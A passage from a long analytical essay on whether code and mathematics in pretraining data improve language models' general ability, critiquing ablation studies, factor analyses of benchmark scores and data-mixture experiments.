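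The task view can accommodate this result, but only if its supporters define the operation that code teaches more narrowly. If that operation were "tracking structure", performance on passive sentences should have improved too. Supporters have to say it is tracking structure in formal output, and they would be doing so after seeing the result. If they redefine the kinds of task after each experiment, no result can disprove the view. The Apple experiment is stronger in this respect because the researchers fixed the target of each dataset before training.

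Petty and colleagues found the four BIG-Bench losses by looking for tasks on which scores fell as the amount of code increased. In a collection this large, some scores would fall by chance, so we can't judge from these examples how common losses are.

Some of the slopes are also more reliable than others. The tables report an R² for each line, which is normally the share of the variation in scores that the line explains. The figures appear to be inverted, because one completely flat line has an R² of 1.000 while the steep line for the harder COGS-vf cases has 0.413. Presumably they show the share that each line leaves unexplained. If so, the proportion of code explains 59% of the variation on those harder cases in the fixed-budget design, and about a quarter of the variation on general knowledge in either design.

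It explains much less of the other BIG-Bench losses. In the additive design, it explains about 3% of the variation for shared word parts, 5% for fantasy scenarios and 0.3% for implied meaning. The charts suggest that the mixtures were ten percentage points apart, in which case that design would have had 30 models. With that many models, anything below about 13% could easily be chance. The implied-meaning task consists of yes-or-no questions on which the models scored about 52%, so they were practically guessing with or without code. General knowledge is the only convincing loss in both designs.

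### Whether code only teaches neat output

Code and the logical expressions in COGS both contain many nested brackets. Earlier models often failed on this dataset because they wrote malformed expressions. Training on code might therefore have taught the models to close their brackets without improving their ability to work out who did what to whom.

To check this, Petty and colleagues counted how many outputs had balanced brackets. On the harder COGS-vf cases, models trained without code balanced them in about 65% of outputs, which left plenty of room to improve. In the fixed-budget design, this proportion fell slightly as code increased (slope −0.033) while accuracy rose (slope 0.147), so better bracket matching can't explain the gain in accuracy.

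The results from the additive design are less clear. The slope for balanced brackets was 0.049, which could account for at most about 30% of the rise in accuracy, even if every newly balanced output was also correct. But among the text-only models with the same totals, the bracket slope was −0.132. Compared with those models, code is associated with a slope 0.18 higher for balanced brackets and 0.21 higher for accuracy, so better-balanced brackets could in principle explain most of code's advantage over text. Both bracket slopes are very noisy, so the cleaner fixed-budget result deserves more weight.

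Balanced brackets are also only one part of correct form. An expression can close every bracket and still have its arguments in the wrong order or format, and code could have helped with that too. In the fixed-budget design, the check rules out only the simplest version of the objection.

### A permutation test on all the tasks

Petty and colleagues compared all the slopes with those that chance alone would produce, because a few chosen tasks can't show how code affects performance across BIG-Bench.

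1. For each task, fit a line to the scores and record its slope. These are the observed slopes.
2. Within each task, shuffle the shares of code among the scores, so that a score from a model with 10% code might now carry the label 70%. Fit the lines again. Any trend in these shuffled slopes is accidental.
3. Measure how the two sets of slopes differ, for example in their mean, their variance (how widely they spread) and their quartiles. A quarter of the slopes lie above the upper quartile and a quarter lie below the lower one.
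4. Mix all the slopes together, divide them at random into two new sets, and measure the same differences. Repeat this 10,000 times.
5. Count how often a random division gives a difference at least as large as the real one, in either direction. That proportion is the *p*-value.

For multiple-choice tasks in the fixed-budget design, the results were as follows.

| Difference between observed and shuffled slopes | *p*-value |
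|---|---|
| Variance | 0.0002 |
| Upper quartile | 0.006 |
| Mean | 0.10 |
| Skew (whether one tail is longer) | 0.21 |
| Lower quartile | 0.74 |

The share of code clearly affected some tasks more than others, and it helped some of them by more than chance would explain. But its average effect across the tasks was not significant. If code had mainly raised one ability that most of these tasks share, the average effect should have been clear, with wider variation between tasks as a by-product.

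The lower quartile is evidence against the opposite claim, that code does widespread harm, because tasks near the bottom of the ranking did no worse than chance would predict. A few large losses would barely change a quartile, so general knowledge could still have suffered. The results are consistent with code helping a minority of tasks a good deal, harming a few, and making little difference to the rest.

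Petty and colleagues summarize their results more favorably, writing that code "in aggregate" tends to improve performance on BIG-Bench at a statistically significant level. They recommend more code for chatbots than some popular training corpora contain. But the significant results are for the variance and the upper quartile, and neither shows that the average task improved. The recommendation also seems doubtful because people use chatbots for facts and fluent English, where the clearest losses occurred.

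An average effect could still exist. Models this small can't do many BIG-Bench tasks at all, and each of those tasks adds a slope near zero, which makes a real average gain harder to detect. But the test also treats the tasks as independent, even though the same models produced all the scores and some tasks are very similar, so the *p*-values are probably too small. The result for the variance is strong enough to remain significant after a fairly large correction, but the result for the mean was already weak.

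### What displacement can explain

Someone who believes in one general ability could reply that the losses come entirely from reducing other data to make room, which is always possible when the training budget is fixed. This is even harder to rule out in *The Magic Correlations*, where code rose from 25% to 45% of the data and curated sources rose from 10% to 30%, while web text fell from 65% to 25%. Because all three shares changed together, the declines on HellaSwag and PIQA could come entirely from the reduction in web text.

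The additive design tests this reply by giving the models all the text back, and the extra text evidently didn't restore their general knowledge. When half the data is code, the fitted line puts general knowledge at about 20% in the fixed-budget design, where the model saw 66 billion tokens of text, and at 19% in the additive design, where it saw twice as much.

The result for passive sentences is similar but less certain. At 50% code, the fitted lines put accuracy at 69% when code replaces text (the fixed-budget design) and 64% when code is added to the text (the additive design). Text-only models trained on as many tokens as the additive mixture score about 82%. The slope in the additive design is too noisy to show that more code means a larger loss, but the gap between models with and without code is large. For shared word parts, the loss roughly halves when no text is removed, so the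 reduction in text may well explain some of it.

Adding code can also reduce a model's knowledge even when no text is removed. A model has limited room for facts, and other material can compete for it. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) mixed useful facts with seven times as much junk data, but trained for eight times as long, so that the model still saw each useful fact 100 times. When the junk resembled random facts, the model stored far fewer of the useful ones. Even after seeing each useful fact 300 times, it stored about a third as much as a model trained without junk that saw each fact 100 times.

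The same mechanism could operate more mildly with code, which isn't random junk and never made up seven eighths of the additive mixtures. That would explain why general knowledge fell even though no text was removed. The drop could also come from the lower share of text, which Petty and colleagues suspect weakens the tendencies a model needs for linguistic tasks. Their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

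### Why displacement can't save a strict one-ability account

A strict one-ability account would fail even if displacement of other text explained every loss, because under that account removing text can also affect scores only through general ability.

Let *a* be the rise in general ability from the added code and *b* the fall from the missing text. The effect on benchmark *i*, with loading *λ*ᵢ, is then

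Δᵢ = *λ*ᵢ*a* − *λ*ᵢ*b* = *λ*ᵢ(*a* − *b*).

The bracket, *a* − *b*, is the same for every benchmark. Suppose arithmetic has a loading of 0.9 and general knowledge a loading of 0.8. If *a* is 0.3 and *b* is 0.1, arithmetic rises by 0.18 and knowledge by 0.16. If *b* is 0.5 instead, both scores fall by those same amounts. No values of *a* and *b* make arithmetic rise and knowledge fall, because the changes are always proportional to the loadings. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt proved this proportionality, which is applied here to a change with two parts.

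A defender of the strict account can explain the observed pattern only by saying that the missing text lowered the knowledge score by more than the score's loading on general ability implies. That's very plausible, since a model can't learn a fact that is missing from its training data. But it means that text affects the knowledge score by a task-specific route, which the strict account rules out. The strict account therefore fails even if the loss of text, rather than the added code, lowered the score.

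The argument holds only if both benchmarks have positive loadings among models like these, and nobody has estimated loadings for BIG-Bench tasks on models of this size. Still, it would be surprising if small models that are better overall were worse at either arithmetic or general knowledge. Both changes must also be real rather than noise, so it's safer to base the argument on the general knowledge result than on the implied meaning result.

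A looser account is still possible, in which code raises general ability a little, while knowledge of facts and English phrasing depends mostly on text. The data of Petty and colleagues are consistent with this, as are the falling knowledge scores that Aryabumi and colleagues found at high shares of code. But the general effect would have to be too small to clearly change the average BIG-Bench slope.

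### How many kinds of task there are

Even if no single ability underlies every benchmark, similar benchmarks can benefit from the same data. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, four of the ten benchmarks are largely school or exam questions: MMLU, SciQ, and the easy and hard halves of a science test called ARC. Among the datasets chosen to match a single benchmark, the four best for any one of these tests were always the four chosen for this group. TriviaQA and WebQuestions, which both ask for short facts, formed a similar pair. Data chosen for PIQA was second best for HellaSwag, and vice versa.

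These groups don't always match the usual categories. *The Magic Correlations* puts seven benchmarks under commonsense, but a mixture that raised one of them often lowered another. In the smaller models, WinoGrande's average correlation with the rest of the group was −0.18. Among tests of whether one sentence follows from another, the correlation between score and the share of code was −0.68 for one benchmark and 0.25 for another. With only nine mixtures, the smaller correlations are weak evidence. Even so, a shared label like "commonsense" doesn't reliably predict which scores will move together when the data changes. The Apple groupings suggest that it is better to group questions by what they require, such as recalling a short fact or picturing a physical scene.

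## The case for several broad abilities instead of one

The Apple groupings also fit a view between the two discussed so far, in which training data affects benchmark scores through a few abilities, each broader than what one benchmark tests but narrower than general ability. For example, code might improve a reasoning ability that programming and mathematics benchmarks both test, without affecting the knowledge that TriviaQA tests.

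### Three factors in 29 models

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) were probably the first to look for broad abilities in language models with factor analysis, in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*. They used the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a large collection of tests. The models had between 410 million and 530 billion parameters, and the newest was from January 2023.

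Burnell and colleagues used several methods to choose the number of factors. A plot of how much variance each further factor adds suggested three or four. The Hull method, which weighs a factor model's fit against its complexity, suggested three, as did a Bayesian analysis that estimates the number from the data. They called the three factors comprehension, reasoning and language modelling, which together account for 82% of the variance in scores.

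The factors are related to different degrees. Reasoning correlates at 0.51 with comprehension but at only 0.22 with language modelling. Instruction-tuned models, which are trained further to follow requests, tended to score higher on reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and lower on language modelling (−0.50). If the tuning caused both differences, a single change to training can improve one ability and harm another.

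With so few models, the evidence is weak. The three-factor model has a CFI of 0.70, well below the usual minimum of 0.90. The reasoning factor depends heavily on two OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, which score 3.1 and 3.6 on it, while no other model scores above 1.04. By my calculation from the published scores, these two account for more than three quarters of the factor's variance. Both belong to the GPT-3.5 generation, whose reasoning ability Yao Fu and colleagues had tentatively attributed to training on code. But the factor scores don't show whether code, instruction tuning or something else made these two models score higher.

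*From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) later analyzed more models, 60 in all, on 44 tasks. It split broad factors such as language understanding into several narrower skills, which stayed stable when the researchers left out some of the tasks or models.

### Epoch's second component

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which then covered 39 benchmarks. It keeps only benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The first principal component accounts for about half the variance. In a parallel analysis, the second component is only borderline significant, and the rest look like noise.

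These seven benchmarks make up more than 80% of the second component.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operating a computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operating a computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Predicting motion from pictures | −0.28 |
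| VideoMME | Understanding videos | −0.35 |

A model scores high on this component if it is good at long tasks with tools but comparatively bad at vision and mathematics. The five highest scorers are all Claude models and the five lowest are all from OpenAI, hence the name "Claudiness".

Epoch AI distinguishes two explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, one ability governs performance on very different tasks, and developers can only raise or lower that ability. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but developers pay to improve all of them because customers want them. Epoch AI takes the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's investment in agentic coding evidently didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

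But a component that separates two companies' models may reflect what each company chose to train for rather than an ability, and those choices change. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that Claude models still do better at software engineering than expected from their general index. In mathematics, Opus 4.6 and 4.7 are within one point of their general index, while earlier models had larger gaps. Epoch AI's method of filling in missing scores may also have strengthened the component. It estimated each missing score from the five most similar models, which for a Claude model were probably often other Claude models.

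### Four axes, with some help

A 2026 extension of the Epoch index rates every model on four abilities instead of one. A higher rating on any of them raises a model's predicted score on every benchmark, so strength in one ability can compensate for weakness in another.

- Fluid intelligence: mainly abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI.
- Scientific knowledge and reasoning: mainly GPQA, FrontierMath, and chemistry and biology questions.
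- Agentic capabilities: mainly long tasks such as SWE-Bench Pro and the Remote Labor Index.
- Legacy question answering: mainly older tests such as BoolQ and OpenBookQA.

The data contain only about 6% of the possible scores, and at first repeated runs of the analysis produced different axes. To make the runs agree, the researchers assumed that new releases in a model family usually improve on old ones. The test-takers also included groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts, and the researchers assumed that experts are at least as good as less skilled people on every axis. With those assumptions, four axes predicted left-out scores better than three and far better than one.

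The researchers compared only one, three and four axes, so this doesn't establish that there are four abilities. Some of the advantage over a single axis probably comes from the human test-takers, who tend to find abstract puzzles easy and graduate-level science hard, while many models show the opposite pattern. The legacy axis also partly reflects how old the models are, because nobody had run its most typical benchmarks on recent ones.

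### Separating size from ability

In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis, Ryan Kearns examines whether such factors represent abilities or only model size. Kearns analysed the scores of 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. Parallel analysis suggested five factors.

Kearns compares two existing methods. A factor model allows for error specific to each test but has no term for model size, so if larger models do better on almost every test, it will produce a large factor that follows size. The other method, which Ruan and colleagues call observational scaling laws, calculates principal components from the scores, treats them as abilities, and relates them to training computation. This method accounts for size but has no separate error term for each test, so quirks of individual tests end up in the estimated abilities.

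The combined model keeps the errors and lets size affect each ability at its own rate:

*η*ⱼ = *w*ⱼ log *n* + *u*ⱼ,

where *η*ⱼ is ability *j*, *n* is the number of parameters, *w*ⱼ is how strongly the ability depends on size, and *u*ⱼ is the part that size doesn't explain. This distinction is useful for ablations, which keep *n* constant, so that a change in training data could affect an ability only through *u*ⱼ.

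In the ordinary factor model, one factor accounts for 72% of the variance the tests share. In the combined model, the three largest factors account for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the general factor was an illusion caused by the language models' size.

The results don't support that conclusion, because the combined model also replaces accuracy with log-odds corrected for guessing. A version with this change but without size gave almost the same split of 41%, 37% and 14%, so the change of scale broke up the dominant factor. Size doesn't explain most of the agreement between tests either. When Kearns removed the part of each score that size predicts, the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

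Kearns also tested how well each method predicts a task left out of the analysis, using the weaker 80% of models to predict the scores of the stronger 20%. The average squared error was 1.16 for the combined model, 1.47 for the scaling method and 3.56 for size alone. The gap between the first two isn't statistically significant, and about 70% of it comes from a single task. The abilities clearly add information beyond size, but Kearns didn't include a model with only one ability, so we can't tell whether five were necessary.

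The number of factors that researchers find clearly depends on the data and the method.

| Analysis | Data | Basis for the number | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 models, 27 tasks | Hull method, Bayesian estimate | 3 |
| Epoch AI | Benchmarks since 2023, models with 8 or more scores | Parallel analysis | 1, perhaps 2 |
| Four-axis index | About 6% of possible scores | Agreement between runs, prediction of left-out scores | 4 |
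| *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* | 4,395 models, 19 tasks | Parallel analysis | 5 |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | Parallel analysis | 1 |

### What several abilities predict for ablations

With *k* abilities, the effect of a data change on benchmark *i* is

Δᵢ = *λ*ᵢ₁Δ*η*₁ + *λ*ᵢ₂Δ*η*₂ + … + *λ*ᵢₖΔ*η*ₖ,

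where *λ*ᵢⱼ is the benchmark's loading on ability *j*. Different data changes can move the abilities by different amounts, but the loadings stay the same. Every effect profile must therefore be a weighted sum of the same *k* patterns. In geometric terms, all the profiles lie in a space of at most *k* dimensions, however many benchmarks there are.

Suppose a language model has two abilities, reasoning and knowledge, and a developer removes code, web text and mathematics, one at a time, from a training mixture that also contains books and question-and-answer pages. In this invented example, removing code lowers reasoning by 0.6 but raises knowledge by 0.2, because other text takes its place. Removing web text lowers knowledge by 0.6 and raises reasoning by 0.2. Removing mathematics, which includes a lot of prose, lowers both by 0.2.

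| Benchmark | Loading on reasoning | Loading on knowledge | Without code | Without web text | Without mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 0.9 | 0.0 | −0.54 | +0.18 | −0.18 |
| Mathematics | 0.7 | 0.2 | −0.38 | +0.02 | −0.18 |
| Reading | 0.3 | 0.6 | −0.06 | −0.30 | −0.18 |
| Facts | 0.0 | 0.8 | +0.16 | −0.48 | −0.16 |

The last column is exactly half the sum of the two before it, so you can calculate the third ablation's profile from the first two. That profile also closely resembles a small loss of general ability, so one ablation with even effects is weak evidence for a single ability.

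If removing mathematics had instead lowered the mathematics score by 0.50 and left the other three effects as they are, two abilities couldn't explain the result. The programming score implies that reasoning fell by 0.18 / 0.9 = 0.2, and the facts score implies that knowledge fell by 0.16 / 0.8 = 0.2. Together these predict a fall of only 0.18 in the mathematics score, so no changes in reasoning and knowledge would match all four scores.

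The test doesn't depend on the names of the abilities. If two different blends of reasoning and knowledge replaced the original pair, the loadings would change, but the blends could produce the same set of profiles.

Testing for several abilities this way requires enough separate ingredients in the training mixture. If a mixture contained only code, mathematics and web text, their shares would sum to one, so a fixed-budget experiment could vary only two of them independently. As long as scores depend roughly linearly on the shares, the changes in scores across all benchmarks would then fit two patterns, even if every benchmark required its own skill. To test for two abilities, the developer therefore has to vary more than two things independently.

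### A rough check on published scores

The Apple experiment allows a rough version of this test. The earlier table gives scores on four benchmarks for five models, each trained on differently chosen web text. I measure each model's difference from the one trained on MMLU-like text, in percentage points.

| Text chosen to resemble | MMLU | HellaSwag | TriviaQA | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | −24.3 | +10.7 | −9.7 | +7.9 |
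| TriviaQA | −10.8 | −0.4 | +23.5 | +1.0 |
| PIQA | −26.0 | +9.7 | −8.0 | +8.5 |
| All ten benchmarks | −4.1 | +9.1 | +15.1 | +7.2 |

If two abilities explained these scores, the last row should be a weighted sum of the first two rows. The closest such sum gives −8.8, +0.8, +13.0 and +1.4, about 8 points too low for HellaSwag and 6 too low for PIQA. With a third pattern, taken from the last row itself, the PIQA row fits to within about 1 point.

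These four benchmarks seem to need three abilities: one for exams, one for short facts and one for everyday scenes, which HellaSwag and PIQA apparently share. That shared ability gives the middle view some support, but three abilities for four benchmarks is only a small simplification. The check also assumes that scores rise linearly with ability, and I can't estimate the noise from one set of scores. Repeating it with all ten benchmarks would be much more informative.

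### Why the abilities have to be fixed beforehand

The check also shows a weakness of the middle view, which is that it can fit more results by assuming more abilities. Two abilities did not fit the results, but three did. Four would fit any results on four benchmarks perfectly, so the theory would predict nothing.

*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) shows that a good fit can be misleading. It compares six possible structures, using answers to individual questions from more than 4,000 models on six benchmarks. The table below shows five of the structures. A lower RMSEA means a better fit. The last column gives the probability that the fitted structure ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, among answers left out of the fitting.

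| Structure | RMSEA | Prediction of left-out answers |
|---|---|---|
| One general factor | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| A separate factor for each benchmark | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| Correlated factors, one for each benchmark | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| General factor plus one for each benchmark | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| The same, with correlated benchmark factors | 0.04 | 0.77 |

The most flexible structure fit best but predicted much worse than a single factor. Flexible structures also still fit well when Hardy and colleagues assigned the questions to benchmarks at random. Their preferred structure, a general factor plus one for each benchmark, differs slightly from the middle view, in which several benchmarks share a factor. They didn't test that arrangement, so the study is more a warning about method than evidence against broad abilities.

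Research on data mixtures has a similar problem. In *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization*, Li, Gu and Zhang (2026) treat each dataset as a blend of *k* hidden "intrinsic domains" and assume that the mixture affects loss only through the total share of each domain. Their formula predicted loss better than two earlier ones, and they used it to choose data for a model with 55 billion parameters. But they infer the domains from the same kind of experiment that the formula then predicts, and they report that it works well for different values of *k*, so the formula is useful for choosing data but can't show how many abilities there are.

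A fair test would estimate the loadings from other models and fix them before looking at the ablations. With *d* benchmarks, *k* abilities and *m* ablations, the prediction could then fail in *m*(*d* − *k*) independent ways. If the researcher has to estimate the loadings from the ablations themselves, that number falls to (*d* − *k*)(*m* − *k*). In the invented example, the first method gives six independent checks and the second gives two.

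The other models have to differ in ways that let the abilities vary separately. If every developer adds code and mathematics together, two abilities will rise together and look like one factor. An ablation that separates them would then seem to refute the theory, even though the choice of models caused the error.

In *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy*, Hamidieh, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026) assembled a more suitable collection of 52 models with documented data mixtures, including some trained without code or without both code and mathematics. For each of 11 benchmarks, they estimated how much faster or slower than average the loss falls with data from each of eight sources. On HumanEval, the coefficients are 0.47 for code and 1.34 for mathematics; on MBPP, they are 0.59 and 1.44. Loss on the two programming benchmarks therefore responds to data in nearly the same way, as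 expected if both depend on the same ability. However, the researchers warn that even these mixtures vary along only a few dimensions, so a small number of effect patterns might reflect the developers' choices of data instead of the models' abilities.

### What this costs a single index

If there are several abilities, an index combines them, and its choice of benchmarks determines how much each one counts. In the invented example, the average of the four scores falls by about 0.21 without code, 0.15 without web text and 0.18 without mathematics. The falls are similar, but removing code mainly harms reasoning and removing web text mainly harms knowledge. A rise of 0.19 in the index could likewise mean that reasoning rose by 0.40, that knowledge rose by 0.475, or that both rose by less. Someone trying to trace the rise to a change in training data can't tell from the index which abilities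 rose.

Real training choices may produce such opposing effects. Hardy and colleagues found that models tuned to follow instructions scored much higher on the factor specific to an instruction-following benchmark. They scored lower on the factor specific to MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning about stories, although that estimate was less reliable. They scored only slightly lower on the general factor.

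Publishing a separate index for each field doesn't necessarily show how fast each ability is improving. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and re-estimates only the models' capabilities, using benchmarks from a single field. This shows whether a model is unusually good at mathematics compared with other models. But the method scales every field to improve at the same overall pace as the general index, so it can't show whether mathematics has improved faster than software engineering. Explaining progress in each ability would require separate scales that don't assume a common pace, and enough models tested on the same benchmarks to estimate those scales.

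## Whether code and mathematics transfer, or the worked reasoning mixed in with them

Studies that find broad benefits from code often count notebooks, markup and forum answers as code, as Aryabumi and colleagues did, so it can be hard to tell which part of the training data helped. A notebook about a statistics problem contains a program, but it usually also explains the steps in English. If a model gets better at mathematics after training on such notebooks, the explanations may have helped more than the programs.

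Zhao and colleagues tried to separate the effect of code from that of worked reasoning in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* (ICML 2026). They conclude that standalone code improves programming but not reasoning in general, and that documents with visible, step-by-step reasoning better explain the gains others attributed to code. Their experiments mostly support the first conclusion, but the second is less secure because they never trained a model without the step-by-step documents.

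### Separating programs from explanations

Zhao and colleagues' corpus has about 10 trillion tokens in seven domains: web text, code, mixed code and text, mathematics, Wikipedia, books, and multilingual text. Documents in the code domain come mainly from GitHub, are meant to solve programming problems, and are more than 60% code after comments and boilerplate are removed. The researchers also stripped comments and explanations from this domain. The mixed domain contains notebooks, question-and-answer pages, Markdown documents and fragments of web pages. The mathematics domain includes some synthetic data.

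They then removed either standalone code or mathematics and scaled up the other six domains in proportion. They kept the mixed documents in every version, so the code ablation measures only what standalone programs add to a corpus that already contains explained code.

The main models are mixtures of experts, in which each layer has many small subnetworks (the experts) and a router that sends each token to a few of them. The largest model has 64 experts per layer. Two of the four smaller models are dense, meaning that every token passes through the whole network.

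The paper doesn't give the share of each domain or mention repeated runs with different random seeds. The models were also probably trained on only a small part of the 10 trillion tokens. The paper describes 24,000 training steps with 2,048 sequences each, or about 49 million sequences. At 4,096 tokens per sequence, a common length, that comes to about 200 billion tokens. Covering the whole corpus would have required sequences of about 200,000 tokens.

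### The effects on the largest model

For the largest model, Zhao and colleagues report the effects as percentages. These are the effects of including standalone code.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Effect of including code |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School word problems | +0.4% |
| CMath | Chinese school problems | −3% |
| MathBench | Mathematics at several levels | −10.2% |
| College Math | University mathematics | −12.5% |
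| MATH | Competition problems | −22.6% |
| OlympiadBench | Olympiad problems | −47.2% |
| Minerva-Math | Advanced quantitative problems | −71.5% |
| PIQA | Physical tasks | −2.1% |
| HellaSwag | Everyday scenes | −2.4% |

Programming improved greatly, as expected, and the other domains evidently can't replace code for this purpose. Hamidieh and colleagues found something similar in their collection of models. Without code, the exponent that describes how fast loss on HumanEval falls with more data dropped from 0.45 to 0.18. This means that doubling the data removes only 12% of the loss that more data can remove, instead of about 27%.

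Including mathematics had mixed effects on programming. Scores rose by 37% on CodeForces and 11% on LiveCodeBench, which both contain competitive programming problems. But they fell by 6% on MBPP and 17% on CruxEval, which tests whether a model can work out a short function's output or input. Scores on HellaSwag fell by 3%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that competitive programming needs the algorithmic and symbolic thinking found in mathematical texts.

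Both profiles would contradict the strict one-ability account if taken at face value, and the mathematics profile would even be a problem for a single programming ability. But the largest percentages come from benchmarks on which the smaller models score very low, where small changes can look large.

### Scores from the smaller models

The appendix gives absolute scores for the four smaller models. Each pair in this table shows the percentage score without the named domain, then with it.

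| Domain and benchmark | 32 experts | 16 experts | Dense, 5 billion parameters | Dense, 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code: MATH-500 | 33.6 → 26.4 | 27.0 → 24.0 | 45.4 → 38.0 | 25.6 → 22.8 |
| Code: OlympiadBench | 9.3 → 10.2 | 10.8 → 14.2 | 12.9 → 15.6 | 0.6 → 4.2 |
| Code: Minerva-Math | 13.6 → 9.9 | 13.2 → 9.9 | 14.3 → 18.0 | 7.0 → 7.4 |
| Code: GSM8K | 56.5 → 54.6 | 49.7 → 46.4 | 63.1 → 64.6 | 29.6 → 27.0 |
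| Mathematics: CodeForces | 3.9 → 5.6 | 1.2 → 1.2 | 5.9 → 1.2 | 1.2 → 1.2 |
| Mathematics: LiveCodeBench | 5.6 → 4.9 | 5.4 → 6.1 | 9.3 → 8.5 | 1.3 → 0.7 |
| Mathematics: CruxEval | 21.1 → 24.8 | 14.3 → 19.1 | 34.9 → 35.9 | 11.9 → 13.4 |

Zhao and colleagues write that the smaller models show the same qualitative pattern as the largest one. The programming gains and the losses on MATH, here measured on a sample of 500 problems, do follow that pattern, but several other headline results don't. Code raised OlympiadBench scores in all four smaller models but lowered them by 47% in the largest. Mathematics raised CruxEval scores in all four but lowered them by 17% in the largest. CodeForces scores improved in only one of the four, and LiveCodeBench scores fell in three.

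The effects may depend on model size, or they may be noise. The table also contains apparent mistakes. Four of the five category averages are identical for the models with 32 and 16 experts, even though the underlying scores differ. The 32-expert model without mathematics scores 20% on PIQA, where guessing would score 50%.

The safest conclusion is that standalone code greatly helps programming but doesn't reliably help much else. Similarly, according to the abstract on the conference's page, code's influence on reasoning "remains limited". The stronger claim, that code sharply harms difficult mathematics, depends mainly on MATH, the only difficult benchmark on which all the models' results agree.

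### How much of the harm could be missing mathematics

Even the loss on MATH may have little to do with code, because removing code also gave the model more mathematics. The increase would be about 25% if code made up a typical 20% of the corpus.

In the mathematics ablation, removing all the mathematics lowered the MATH-500 score by an average of 20.2 points across the four smaller models. If each extra token of mathematics helps as much as the average one already in the corpus, 25% more should add about 5.1 points. The table compares this kind of rough estimate with the results when code was absent.

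| Benchmark | Expected change from 25% more mathematics | Observed change without code |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | +5.1 | +5.1 |
| GSM8K | +5.6 | +1.6 |
| OlympiadBench | +2.2 | −2.6 |

On these assumptions, the extra mathematics accounts for the whole gain on MATH-500, and code does no harm there. Code also helps by about 4 points on GSM8K and 5 on OlympiadBench. These estimates are probably too high, because additional data usually brings diminishing gains, and the true share of code is unknown. But displacement could still explain a large part of the apparent harm.

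Other experiments also suggest that training on code is unlikely to do models much harm. In *MobileLLM-R1*, a different team, Zhao, Chang and colleagues, found that leaving out a large collection of code made models worse at predicting both code and mathematics. Leaving out mathematics mostly affected how well they predicted mathematics. The team removed the code collection as a whole, so some of the loss may have come from losing the explanations inside it. The largest losses in all three areas measured came from leaving out FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages.

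*MegaMath* (2025) describes an experiment in which code replaced mathematical text. The researchers continued training a model with about one billion parameters on 5 billion tokens, using code they had selected for its relevance to mathematics. They then tested the model by having it solve mathematics problems in words and by having it write Python programs to compute the answers.

| Ratio of code to text | Solutions in words (%) | Solutions in Python (%) |
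|---|---|---|
| Text only | 19.0 | 15.6 |
| 12.5% | 19.3 | 17.4 |
| 20% | 19.5 | 18.4 |
| 33.3% | 16.4 | 17.5 |
| 50% | 17.5 | 18.8 |

A moderate amount of code barely changed the scores for solutions in words, even though it replaced mathematics, but larger amounts lowered them by 1.5 to 2.6 points. Scores for solutions in Python improved at every ratio. The results at 33.3% and 50% are out of order, which suggests that differences of about a point are noise. Code helped these models write mathematics as programs much more than it helped them reason in words, which fits the milder version of Zhao and colleagues' conclusion.

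A better test of standalone code would replace it with ordinary web text and keep the amount of mathematics fixed. Petty and colleagues' experiment came close to this because its mixtures had no separate mathematics portion. Arithmetic improved even when code replaced text, but the questions were multiple choice and much simpler than competition problems.

### Mathematical texts that look like code

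Zhao and colleagues also tried to find the mathematical texts that help reasoning most, which they call "cognitive scaffolds". They trained a simple text classifier to recognize organized text, using 200,000 samples of code and 200,000 samples of ordinary web text. They applied it to the mathematics domain and kept the texts it rated as code-like. An audit of a sample found no leftover code.

Their example of such a text is a problem, to find all integers *n* such that *n*² + *n* + 1 divides *n*⁵ + *n*² + 1, and its solution in labelled steps. The solution first shows that *n*³ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by *n*² + *n* + 1, uses this to simplify the larger expression, and then narrows down the possible values of *n*. A reader can see what each step is for and which earlier result it uses.

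The researchers replaced part of the mathematics with these texts, keeping the total share of mathematics the same. Mathematics scores rose by 17.6% on average, with gains of 48% on OlympiadBench, 30% on College Math, 23% on MATH and 15% on MathBench. Scores fell by 6% on GSM8K and 2% on CMath. Programming scores changed by only about 1%. Zhao and colleagues think that formal structure hinders a model on easy problems, which it can often solve directly in ordinary language.

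This experiment has a cleaner design than the code ablation because the amount of mathematics doesn't change. It shows that the choice of mathematical texts matters, but not that their structure is responsible. The selected texts are about five times as long as those in the comparison corpus but contain only about 1.3 times as many steps, and they may also be more advanced or better written. The classifier's precision of 99.98% doesn't rule out these other explanations, because it measures how well the classifier recognizes code, not whether it recognizes good reasoning. A useful control would be mathematical texts of the same length and difficulty but with a looser structure.

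The gains were also in mathematics and came from mathematical data. Zhao and colleagues suggest that such texts could help with program verification or experimental design, but they didn't test either. Scores on the hard and easy mathematics benchmarks moved in opposite directions, which is hard to explain even by a change in a single mathematical ability. If step-by-step reasoning were the main thing that transfers from code to other subjects, we would also expect it to improve at least some programming scores, but it made almost no difference to them.

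### Which experts the models use

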